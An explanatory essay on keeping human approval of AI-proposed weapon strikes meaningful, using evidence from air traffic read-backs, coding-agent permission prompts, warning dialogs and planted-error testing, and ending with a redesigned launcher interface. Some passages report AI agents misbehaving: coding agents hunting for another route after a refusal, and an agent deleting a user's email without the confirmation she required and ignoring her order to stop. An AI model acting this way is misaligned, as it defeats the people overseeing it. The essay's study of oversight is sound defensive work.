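In a conversation, operators also type "yes" for things other than approving a strike. The software may ask "shall I zoom in on the north road?" and "do you want the drones' fuel levels?" before it asks "confirm engagement?" Operators answer most of the routine questions without thinking, and no harm results. A designer can put a firing button under a cover, away from the other controls, so that pressing it feels like a different act. In a chat, the operator approves a strike in the same box as everything else, with a word they have already typed many times that day.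 The answer can also be ambiguous. If the software writes "Two launchers found. Do you want to see the video first, or confirm engagement?", a hurried "yes" could mean either.

A language model will probably word its request differently each time. This might slow habituation, since the students in the app-store experiment refused more dangerous apps when the box kept changing its appearance. But that box still listed the permissions in plain words, whereas in a chat the text itself changes. One request may mention "the launchers on the north road" and the next "both vehicles on the northern route", and the operator can't tell whether the different wording reflects a different situation. The varied wording gives the operator more to read but no new information. With a fixed layout, operators at least know where to look for the name of the road.

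The main advantage of a conversation is that the operator can ask questions before answering. A fixed dialog allows only the answers its designer provided. In a chat, the operator can type "which road do you mean?" or "what were those drones doing before?", and the answer to the second would reveal the unguarded convoy. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study often missed unrequested changes of this kind.

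Questions are less useful against a false belief, because the answer may come from the same source as the error. If the operator asks "are you sure these are launchers?", the software may repeat its label with a confident explanation that adds no evidence. Asking when the picture was taken is better, and sending a drone for another look, as in Palantir's demonstration, is better still. But the operator has to think of doing either, which is unlikely when nothing seems wrong and time is short.

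The software can also ask the operator questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and only 11% were to get approval. An operator can't answer a question such as "the north road by the bridge or the one by the depot?" with "yes" and has to supply information the software lacks. But the software asks such a question only if it detects the ambiguity, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

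### How well reading an order back works

Air traffic control depends on a conversational check. A controller gives a clearance, such as "fly heading 090", the pilot repeats it (the read-back), and the controller listens for mistakes (the hear-back). When the launcher software repeats the order before asking for confirmation, it has the pilot's role and the operator has the controller's.

In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, a study for the US aviation authority, Cardosi (1993) analysed 47 hours of radio tapes from eight centres that direct aircraft between airports. About half the hours came from busy periods and the rest from moderately busy ones. Pilots made 27 errors in reading back the 3,576 clearances on the tapes, and controllers missed three of those errors, or 11%. With so few errors, the true share missed could be anywhere from about 2% to 29%.

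Controllers did worse in a study by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold, which Cardosi cites. It covered 42 hours of radio traffic at approach control facilities, which handle aircraft near airports. Pilots there also made errors in fewer than 1% of read-backs, but controllers corrected only half of those errors. Cardosi advised pilots to ask when in doubt rather than rely on controllers to catch their errors.

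Catching even half is a good result for errors this rare. The radiologists in the mammogram study missed 30% of cancers when about 1% of their cases showed cancer, and en route controllers apparently missed a smaller share of errors that were rarer still. The controllers have the advantage of already knowing the right answer, because they gave the clearance a few seconds earlier. An operator who ordered a strike on the north road has the same advantage when checking the road, but not when checking whether the vehicles are launchers, because nobody told the operator that answer beforehand.

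Read-back also works because pilots repeat what they understood. A pilot who misheard "090" as "190" will probably say "190". Software that copies the operator's words into its summary would produce a perfect read-back of an order it had misinterpreted. The summary can reveal a misreading only if the software generates it from the plan, for example as a map with the two vehicles marked.

Read-back guards against slips and misunderstandings, but it does little about a mistaken belief or a wrong goal. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) summarises an earlier analysis of incidents in which the Kansas City centre lost radio contact with an aircraft. In 14% of them the controller had given the pilot the wrong frequency, about as many as the 13% that investigators attributed to pilot error. A pilot who repeats a wrong frequency accurately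 passes the read-back check.

Long messages lead to more errors than short ones. In Cardosi's tapes, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors. That is roughly one error in 20 long clearances, compared with one in 170 for the rest. The rate for long clearances is rough because it rests on about seven errors, but requests to repeat a message also became more common with length. Cardosi suggested that two short transmissions may work better than one long one when the pilot isn't expecting a long message. A plan that names a road, two vehicles, two drones and a time has more than five pieces of information.

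Mistakes about who was speaking were corrected less often. In 29 cases the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and only 39% of these mismatches led to a correction. Some were probably harmless, because the controller recognised the voice or could see on the radar that the right aircraft was responding. But if the wrong aircraft has accepted a clearance, a perfect read-back of the numbers won't help. A weapon operator would make the equivalent mistake by carefully checking the number of drones and the time to impact but never checking that the vehicles are the right ones.

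Some pilots answer a clearance with just "roger" instead of reading it back. Cardosi points out that this is often necessary on a crowded frequency, but that it gives the controller no chance to catch a misunderstanding. Like "roger", the operator's "yes" shows that the operator received the software's request, but not that the operator understood which road it referred to.

Written messages remove some of these problems. Lennertz and colleagues studied ten hours of radio traffic from June 2016, before the Kansas City centre began sending routine instructions as text. Most of the read-back errors concerned changes of radio frequency, and almost 2% of transmissions overlapped with or blocked another one. Text can't be misheard, and a pilot can reread it instead of relying on memory. But the researchers note that a controller can still send a clearance by accident and a pilot can misread one.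 An operator who types orders to a drone swarm should likewise have fewer misunderstandings than one who speaks them over a noisy channel.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents resemble conversational weapon interfaces more closely. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent decides how to carry it out and asks permission before some actions, such as deleting a file or running a command. The developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

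Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%. The company sees the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it also says that most of the commands are probably safe. As with doctors' overrides, the approval rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

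Anthropic therefore measured how often people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The automatic checker judged the same commands.

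| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the checker caught 937 (89%). The testers refused six of the 116 that the checker let through, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by less than one percentage point.

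The 13.6% is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If that rate was 3%, as it is for ordinary users, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, compared with 2.8 for the careful reviewer in the earlier example.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would explain this decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Careful readers get through fewer prompts, so the testers who reached the fiftieth may have been working quickly from the start.

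The results also call for caution because the testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the automatic checker the default in its product. The difference was so large that a fairer test would probably show one in the same direction, though it might be smaller.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is the best sign in the coding data that a conversation can encourage judgment. However, people expect to revise plans, so a rejection may just be a request for changes and doesn't necessarily mean the user found an error.

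Independent studies mostly find that many people don't review requests closely, but they rely heavily on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). One interviewee said that careful checking defeats the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

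Respondents also said they paid more attention to riskier requests. Of the 107, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they hadn't expected. These answers conflict with Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The samples differ, but people are also poor judges of their own attention, like the pilots who "remembered" signs that weren't there. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more respondents became less careful over time than the 33.6% who admitted it.

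A developer may carefully review the code an agent writes and still approve its actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing the finished code won't reveal actions that leave no trace in it, such as sending a file to an outside service.

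However, developers who inspected the exact lines the agent had changed were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the list of changes gives them something concrete to check. The survey can't rule out that careful people tend both to inspect changes and to review risky actions closely.

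Some prompts give too little information for a careful check, however attentive the user is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on a mode that approves everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, and some reports belong to both groups. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The prompt "Confirm engagement?" has the same defect when the display shows a label and a time to impact but no picture of the vehicle.

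Plain descriptions and few prompts help, but not enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, involving things like purchases, messages and private data, and seven of the actions exceeded the user's request. People who had to approve every action approved about 40% of those seven. That is much better than Anthropic's testers did, but more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the participants had just practised on similar examples.

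Another group in the experiment first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up, and then they usually approved. Yan's groups differed in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show why this one did worse. The result is still evidence against the idea that seeing fewer prompts automatically makes people check each one better. Some of the approvals may have been sincere, since a user can be happy with an action they didn't request.

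### Whether experienced users check less or check differently

Experienced users let the agent do more without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which the user interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%.

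Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of supervision than they look. Anthropic classified the reasons for them and found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Users who turn off the prompts can no longer refuse an action at one, so some refusals will become interruptions even if those users are no more watchful. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using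 it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it elsewhere. These developers approved actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. More autonomy was associated with less careful approval in 48 of the 77 combinations of task and action tested. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were also more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The study observed people at only one point in time, so it can't show how anyone changed with experience.

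Both descriptions are probably partly right. Experienced users check individual requests less, and at least some of them watch the work instead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* distinguishes four ways of overseeing an agent: setting limits before it starts, planning the task with it, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result afterwards. Approving each request is only a small part of the second and third. Nobody has shown that users who change their method catch as many errors as they did before. Neither interruption rates nor approval rates measure the share of errors that users catch.

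Users who change a setting so that they interrupt when necessary, instead of approving each step, move from management by consent to management by exception. Weapon operators who did the same could interrupt only during the drone's flight. Reviewing the result afterwards, as 52.3% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents do, can't help the people who were in the vehicle.

### How coding differs from using weapons

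Most coding mistakes are easy to undo because developers can restore old versions of their files. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public service were irreversible, although Claude classified each action in isolation. Approving quickly and repairing the occasional error may therefore be sensible for developers, as Herley argued about security advice. A weapon's impact is always irreversible, so the same habit would be indefensible in an operator with time to check. Even Anthropic, which argues for automatic approval, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

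In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. This may be because they use agents more, and the finding doesn't show that danger makes people careless. But it is a reason not to assume that the seriousness of a strike will keep an operator reading the prompts, even though people say that higher stakes make them more careful.

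Training could make weapon crews better than developers at handling approval requests. Developers generally learn to handle permission prompts by using them, and they can turn them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, according to Anthropic. A commander can forbid crews from turning prompts off, drill them in a checking procedure and test whether they follow it. But training can also teach people to trust the machine, as it did with the Patriot crews of 2003.

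Weapon operators have a harder task than developers approving commands. A developer who reads and understands a dangerous command can usually recognise the danger and refuse it, and an automatic checker can recognise it too, but the wording of a strike request doesn't reveal that the target is mislabelled. Developers also tend to find out when they have approved something bad, because the program stops working or a file is missing, whereas weapon operators often don't.

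## Which designs keep approval a real decision?

Weapon operators who approve a wrong strike often never find out, so experience alone won't teach them to check better, and the approval step has to get them to look. A redesigned step works if operators refuse more wrong engagements without refusing many more right ones, whereas a prompt that is merely annoying makes them refuse more of both. The step must also fit the time available, which may be a few seconds against an incoming missile or several minutes against parked launchers.

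### Fewer prompts

The simplest remedy is to stop asking operators to approve things that don't matter. The launcher software could zoom the map or report fuel levels without permission and ask only before a strike. Operators would then no longer type "yes" to dozens of routine requests a day before approving a strike.

People don't necessarily give prompts more attention when there are fewer of them, though. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules saw fewer prompts but let through more unrequested actions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 that got through, and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule. The rules didn't reliably save time either, once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

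Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential. Moving a drone north may look trivial but leave a convoy unguarded. It is risky to let software learn from past approvals which prompts an operator doesn't need, because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than a preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn. Software that learned from a tired operator would drop the prompts that the operator had stopped reading.

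Dropping trivial prompts adds no delay, so it suits both fast and slow engagements. But it would do little for an air-defence crew, because most Patriot crews in 2003 never fired.

### Changing how the prompt looks

In the three-week app-store study by Vance and colleagues, prompts that changed appearance slowed the decline in refusals but didn't stop it. A single change in appearance seems to lose its effect quickly. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) put the key line of a dialog in yellow on black, following the standard for hazard signs. This worked well on people seeing it for the first time. Among people who had just clicked through the same dialog for two and a half minutes, 15% noticed when the key line changed, compared with 14% for an ordinary dialog.

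Varying the layout of a weapon interface can slow the crew down. A crew with ten seconds to decide must find the target's speed immediately, which is easier if it is always in the same corner. Designers could vary the colours and borders and keep the positions fixed. This would give the operator a reason to look, but it wouldn't help them tell a launcher from a fuel truck.

### Making the operator handle the key fact

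Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had more success with dialogs that disabled the risky option until the person interacted with the key line. They told online workers that the task was to review games. The third game's website prompted them to install a Microsoft plugin, and for some workers the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft". The dialog reached 2,277 people.

A separate experiment tested the same design features on 872 people after showing them a dialog many times, with "yes" as the only answer that worked. The dialog's key line then changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

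| Dialog | Installed, real name | Installed, fake name | Noticed the changed line after repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| A pop-up asks the person to look at the name | 68% | 55% | Not tested |
| The person must swipe the mouse across the name | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| A moving highlight, then a delay (five seconds in all) | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| The person must type the name | 60% | 32% | 73% |

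The fake name made almost no difference with the ordinary dialog. Having people type the name halved the bad installations and barely affected the good ones. The pop-up that only asked people to look did little, which is more evidence against adding a second "are you sure?" prompt after the first.

Typing the publisher's name partly escapes Raskin's objection to random codes, because the name is what the person needs to check.

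But people can read a fact without drawing the right conclusion from it. Of the 31 people who typed the fake name and installed the software, 23 could pick that name from a list afterwards. In the repetition experiment, about a quarter of the typing group copied out the instruction to press "no" and then pressed "yes". One participant reported wanting to carry on, and a few others may have wanted to as well.

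Typing can also lead people to reject requests they should accept. In another experiment, where the dialog asked for access to files, typing cut approvals of an excessive request from 51% to 7%, but also cut approvals of a harmless one from 57% to 23%. The typing groups had only about 30 people each, so the exact figures are unreliable.

The effect seems to survive repetition. A follow-up paper, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), found that more repetition didn't reduce the share of people who noticed the change when the dialog made them interact with the changing text, though it did with some of the delays. Typing stayed slow however often people did it. Swiping got faster with practice, from a median of 37 seconds the first time to under five, and the paper recommended it for that reason.

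Participants in the original experiment had almost nothing to lose. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated it with 1,236 people and added money. Participants earned a little each time they clicked through a harmless dialog and lost all of it if they clicked through one that mattered. Adding money reduced mistakes, and larger sums reduced them further. A first loss also made people more careful, at least briefly. So stakes affect attention, though answering dialogs was the participants' main task and they were not in combat.

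In the launcher case, whether typing catches a mistake depends on what the operator types. Typing "launcher" copies the software's label and would confirm its mistake. Typing the road's name as it appears on the map would catch a strike on the south road. To catch the fuel trucks, the operator has to enter something the software hasn't already supplied, such as a description of the vehicles in the picture. A swipe adds three or four seconds, which a crew facing a missile may not have. Typing is better suited to engagements that last minutes.

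### Enforced delay

A delay keeps the "yes" button inactive for a set time, in the hope that people will think while they wait. For people who were new to it, the five-second delay in the table worked about as well as typing.

Longer waits may make people more reluctant to approve requests without making them better at telling excessive requests from harmless ones. In the file-access experiment, increasing the wait from five seconds to ten cut approvals of the excessive request from 27% to 19% and approvals of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. Each of these groups had fewer than 40 people.

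Delay may work better if it is selective. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that made people wait ten seconds before their final decision only when they had reported high trust in the AI. Their decisions improved. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message, shown before the advice when trust was low, did not help. A weapon interface can't ask operators to rate their trust before each strike, but it could apply the delay after a long run of approvals.

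A delay before approval is most useful when new evidence arrives during it, as the Tornado's changing flight path would have in 2003. Ten more seconds with the same still photograph of a fuel truck would give the operator no new information, so the designer should use the delay to show a fresh picture from the drone. When the target is an incoming missile, a ten-second delay could get the crew killed.

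### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Operators who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's have to look at the evidence. Psychologists call designs that interrupt automatic acceptance in this way cognitive forcing functions.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers, who chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace in pictured meals. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some people had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Comparison groups saw it immediately with an explanation.

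When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first beats a simple wait.

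People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When a suggestion was wrong, they also tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. An army that chose the interface its operators preferred could easily pick a bad one.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who had to write their own answer from a document before seeing the AI's used less of the AI's text, but its errors still lowered the quality of their work. This task involved much more reading than choosing an ingredient, and so would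 checking a strike plan.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions about an AI's plan on 214 people. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions. The paper recommends the question about assumptions, and the group that answered only that question accepted the fewest flawed drafts. But the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not the group without questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for people's traits, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the drafts accurately than the group without questions. Participants considered answering both questions the most helpful, although it wasn't the most effective.

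The closest military test of having people judge before they see advice is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In it, 236 West Point cadets each classified ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds per picture. They answered, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and then confirmed or changed their answer. On the easier pictures, the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer 516 times. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these cases, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education.

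The cadets also rejected correct advice in 44.4% of those cases, about as often as the public did. People who commit to an answer may defend it, and some of the corrections they reject will be right. Kahn and colleagues point to the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

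Every cadet answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped. The cadets were also better than the public at the task itself, scoring 77% against 52% in practice. The experiment does show that a first judgment can take under ten seconds, at least when the picture is simple and the viewer knows which three features to compare.

The value of a first judgment depends heavily on the operator's skill. Suppose operators see each vehicle without the software's label and can tell launchers from fuel trucks 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals with 30 errors, they would disagree with the software on 24 of the errors and on 194 correct proposals. Someone would have to take a second look at 218 vehicles to find 24 mistakes. If training raised the operators' accuracy to 95%, they would disagree on only about 77 vehicles, including 28 or 29 of the errors.

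### Displays that show evidence

A display can present a conclusion ("launcher, engage?") or the evidence for one. People can act faster on a conclusion, but a wrong one misleads them, as the ranked recommendations did in the Tomahawk experiment. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots, discusses critics who think that reducing a complex decision to a recommendation inevitably leaves too much out.

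Adding an explanation to the recommendation isn't a reliable fix. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. A photograph of the vehicles next to a reference picture of the launcher might therefore help, but a paragraph on why the vehicles are launchers probably won't.

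*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested this idea on approval requests from AI agents. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asked to send a harmlessly named file that contained the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

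| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in order of time | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

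As the screens improved, people refused more requests of every kind, but their judgment also improved. Sensitivity, calculated with the formula used earlier for reviewers, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last screen. Most of the gain came from adding information. Arranging it better produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance.

The last screen showed the restriction in the user's own words and the exact action, taken from a recorder that the agent couldn't influence. A sentence above the buttons gave the combined effect: the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen didn't label this a violation, so the person still had to judge whether it was one. Each claim linked to the records behind it.

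Half the requests were unsafe, far more than anyone would meet in practice, and nobody used the screen long enough to get bored with it. People still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the problem ran through several earlier steps, the last screen did no better than the log. The summary also depends on the software that writes it, which detected 89% of violations in a separate test.

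Some displays show how reliable the system is. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one version showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. The West Point cadets did respond to reliability information, changing their answer 8.5% of the time on advice from an extensively tested source and 4.6% of the time when the source was still in testing. But a general statement about testing doesn't identify the case in which a well-tested system is wrong, and a confidence score can be high for a wrong label. The age of the picture and the number of independent sources behind the label would be more informative to an operator.

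Half a minute of review is fine when the target is a parked launcher. A missile-defense crew has time to read one or two facts at most, so the designer has to choose them beforehand. The speed check that Patriot operators had to open in a tab in 2003 should be on the main screen.

### Planted errors and baggage screening

Airports test baggage screeners on the job with threat image projection, in which software inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The software can also show a stored picture of a whole bag with a bomb inside. If the screener flags the bag, a message reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the real bag again. If the screener clears it, a message reports the miss.

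Planting threats among the bags lets the airport measure each screener's detection rate for each kind of threat, which an approval log can't provide. If a screener sees 1,000 bags in a shift and 20 contain a planted threat, the airport has 100 test cases after five shifts, enough to measure a detection rate of 80% to within about eight points. Real bombs are too rare for any screener to see enough of them for this measurement. The airport can also estimate false alarms by comparing the bags that screeners stopped with what searches found.

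Planted threats may improve detection as well as measure it, because they make targets less rare. Missing a planted threat also has an immediate consequence, which real misses often lack, and Busse and colleagues' results suggest that this makes people more careful for a while.

The method measures only how well people catch the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. Screeners may also learn to recognise a planted image by its unnatural edges or because they have seen the same gun before. If a targeting staff's planted errors were all mislabelled vehicles, the results would not show how well the staff catches outdated records, the reported cause of the strike on the school in Minab.

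Planted errors are much more dangerous in a live weapon system than in baggage screening. A screener who misses a false bomb lets an ordinary suitcase onto an aircraft, but an operator who approves a false target may launch a real weapon at whatever is at those coordinates. Software would have to block every such launch, and a fault in that block could also stop a real engagement. A false missile track could spread to neighbouring units, whose crews might take it as confirmation. Crews who know that some targets are tests may hesitate over a real missile, or approve a real strike because they think it's a test. The Hawaii alert began with a similar confusion between an exercise and an attack.

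These dangers are much smaller where people review proposals hours before anyone assigns a weapon. Suppose a staff reviews 500 proposed targets a day and an officer adds ten bad ones, each with evidence against it that a careful reviewer could find. The system reveals and deletes each planted target as soon as the reviewer decides on it, so it never reaches the next stage. At three minutes each, the ten take half an hour of work a day, and after ten days the commander has 100 test cases. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts, its software likewise never ran them. For air defence, planted errors are safe only in a simulator or on a console with no connection to the launchers.

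### A second approver

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If they work independently, both will miss only 4% of errors. If they rely on the same wrong label, they will miss the same errors, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The cockpit crews that Olson described were closer to sharing a wrong label, while the warning officers in Hawaii were closer to working independently.

In Anthropic's coding experiment, testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic checker blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. This rough comparison suggests that the commands the checker missed were also harder for people to catch. An automatic checker in a weapon system may likewise be least reliable on the decisions that the operator finds hardest.

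People may also check less carefully if they know somebody else will check. If two reviewers each catch 60% of the errors instead of 80%, together they catch 84%, barely more than one careful reviewer would. If either can stop a strike, they also wrongly refuse nearly twice as many strikes as one reviewer would, so there is little reason to pay for two.

A second approver is worth having if that person sees different information and doesn't see the first person's answer. For example, a specialist in civilian harm could look at who uses a building while an intelligence officer looks at its record of military use. The second person should also have no other job in the attack. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of AI agents have to pursue their own goal while judging the accuracy, safety and consequences of each step. An operator directing four drones has to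 do both as well.

A second opinion takes minutes unless the other person is already watching the same events. In a fast engagement it may do more harm than good, as it did when the Patriot batteries and their command centre reinforced one another's mistake.

### Undo

In office software, an undo command is often the best replacement for a confirmation prompt. The computer acts immediately, and the user can reverse the action if it was wrong. This takes advantage of people's tendency to notice their slips just after acting, as they did in Fleck and Mitroff's search task. Salerno and colleagues suggest that any remaining prompt should show whether the action is reversible.

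Before the operator releases a weapon, the software can assign a drone, move it into position and point its camera, and the operator can reverse all of these steps. They could run without a prompt if the display shows what each one takes away from other tasks. Only the release of the weapon would need approval, because an explosion can't be undone.

Some weapons also allow an abort in flight, which lets the operator undo a slip they notice immediately. It works poorly when the operator fired because of a false belief, since they have no reason to abort unless new evidence arrives. Aborting also takes time, and in 2003 the operators had only seconds before their missiles hit the F/A-18.

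### The launcher exchange, redesigned

The operator types "engage the two launchers on the north road", as before. The software keeps that sentence on the screen as typed and uses the plan itself to highlight a road on the map. If two roads fit the description, it prompts the operator to choose between "by the bridge" and "by the depot".

The software then shows a new picture of each vehicle, with the time it was taken and no label. The operator marks each one "launcher", "other vehicle" or "can't tell", and only afterwards sees the software's own label. If the operator chose "other vehicle" and the software's label is "launcher", the strike stays on hold and the software offers to send a drone for a closer look. This gives the operator a chance to catch the fuel trucks, which rewording a "confirm engagement?" prompt could not do.

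The prompt then shows a short statement of what the plan would do: "Two drones leave the convoy. The convoy has no cover for 25 minutes. Both vehicles will burn on the north road." Below that, it lists any gaps in the evidence, such as "No check for allied vehicles in the past hour." Ordinary software writes these lines from the plan and the drones' recorded positions, because a language model that had misread the order might repeat its mistake in the summary. A missing check blocks the strike until somebody does the check or a commander accepts the risk.

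The plan and pictures also go to an officer who knows the convoy's route and hasn't seen the operator's answers. That officer decides whether the wrecks would be a problem. The operator may have no way of knowing that the commander needs the road in the evening, and in that case couldn't catch this error by checking more carefully.

The operator approves each vehicle separately by dragging a finger across its outline on the map, in a part of the screen used for nothing else. Typing "yes" has no effect. The operator can refuse by pressing one key and doesn't have to supply another plan. After a refusal, the software may not propose the same strike again in different words. Salerno and colleagues note that coding agents look for another route after a refusal, which would undermine the operator's refusal here. While the drones are in flight, the screen shows how long the operator can still abort.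 If a third launcher drives up, the operator has to approve it separately.

The controls that prevent a weapon's release have to be separate from the chat with the software. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an AI agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her email without confirmation and didn't stop when she told it to. A chat instruction works only if the software follows it, whereas a lock on the weapon's release works even if the software misunderstands.

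All this might take a minute or two, which is acceptable when the targets are parked vehicles. A crew facing a missile needs a different screen, with the target's speed and height beside the software's label and a single, separate control for firing. The system should hold fire unless someone consents, as the Patriot does with Weapon Safe on. Most of the judgment has to happen earlier, when commanders decide what counts as a missile and crews practise on false tracks. Hawley's team found that each change to the Patriot's controls required more training, and he concluded in *Armed Forces Journal* that well-designed equipment "still requires well-trained soldiers".

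Nobody has tested this combination, and the parts might interfere with each other. Operators could come to treat the unlabelled pictures as a chore and choose "launcher" every time. A trial would compare the old and new versions on planted errors in a simulator over months. It would need about 60 planted errors for each version, spread over many operators, to tell a detection rate of 75% from one of 50% with the usual statistical confidence. It would also have to count how many sound engagements the operators refused and how many launchers drove away while the operators were deciding.
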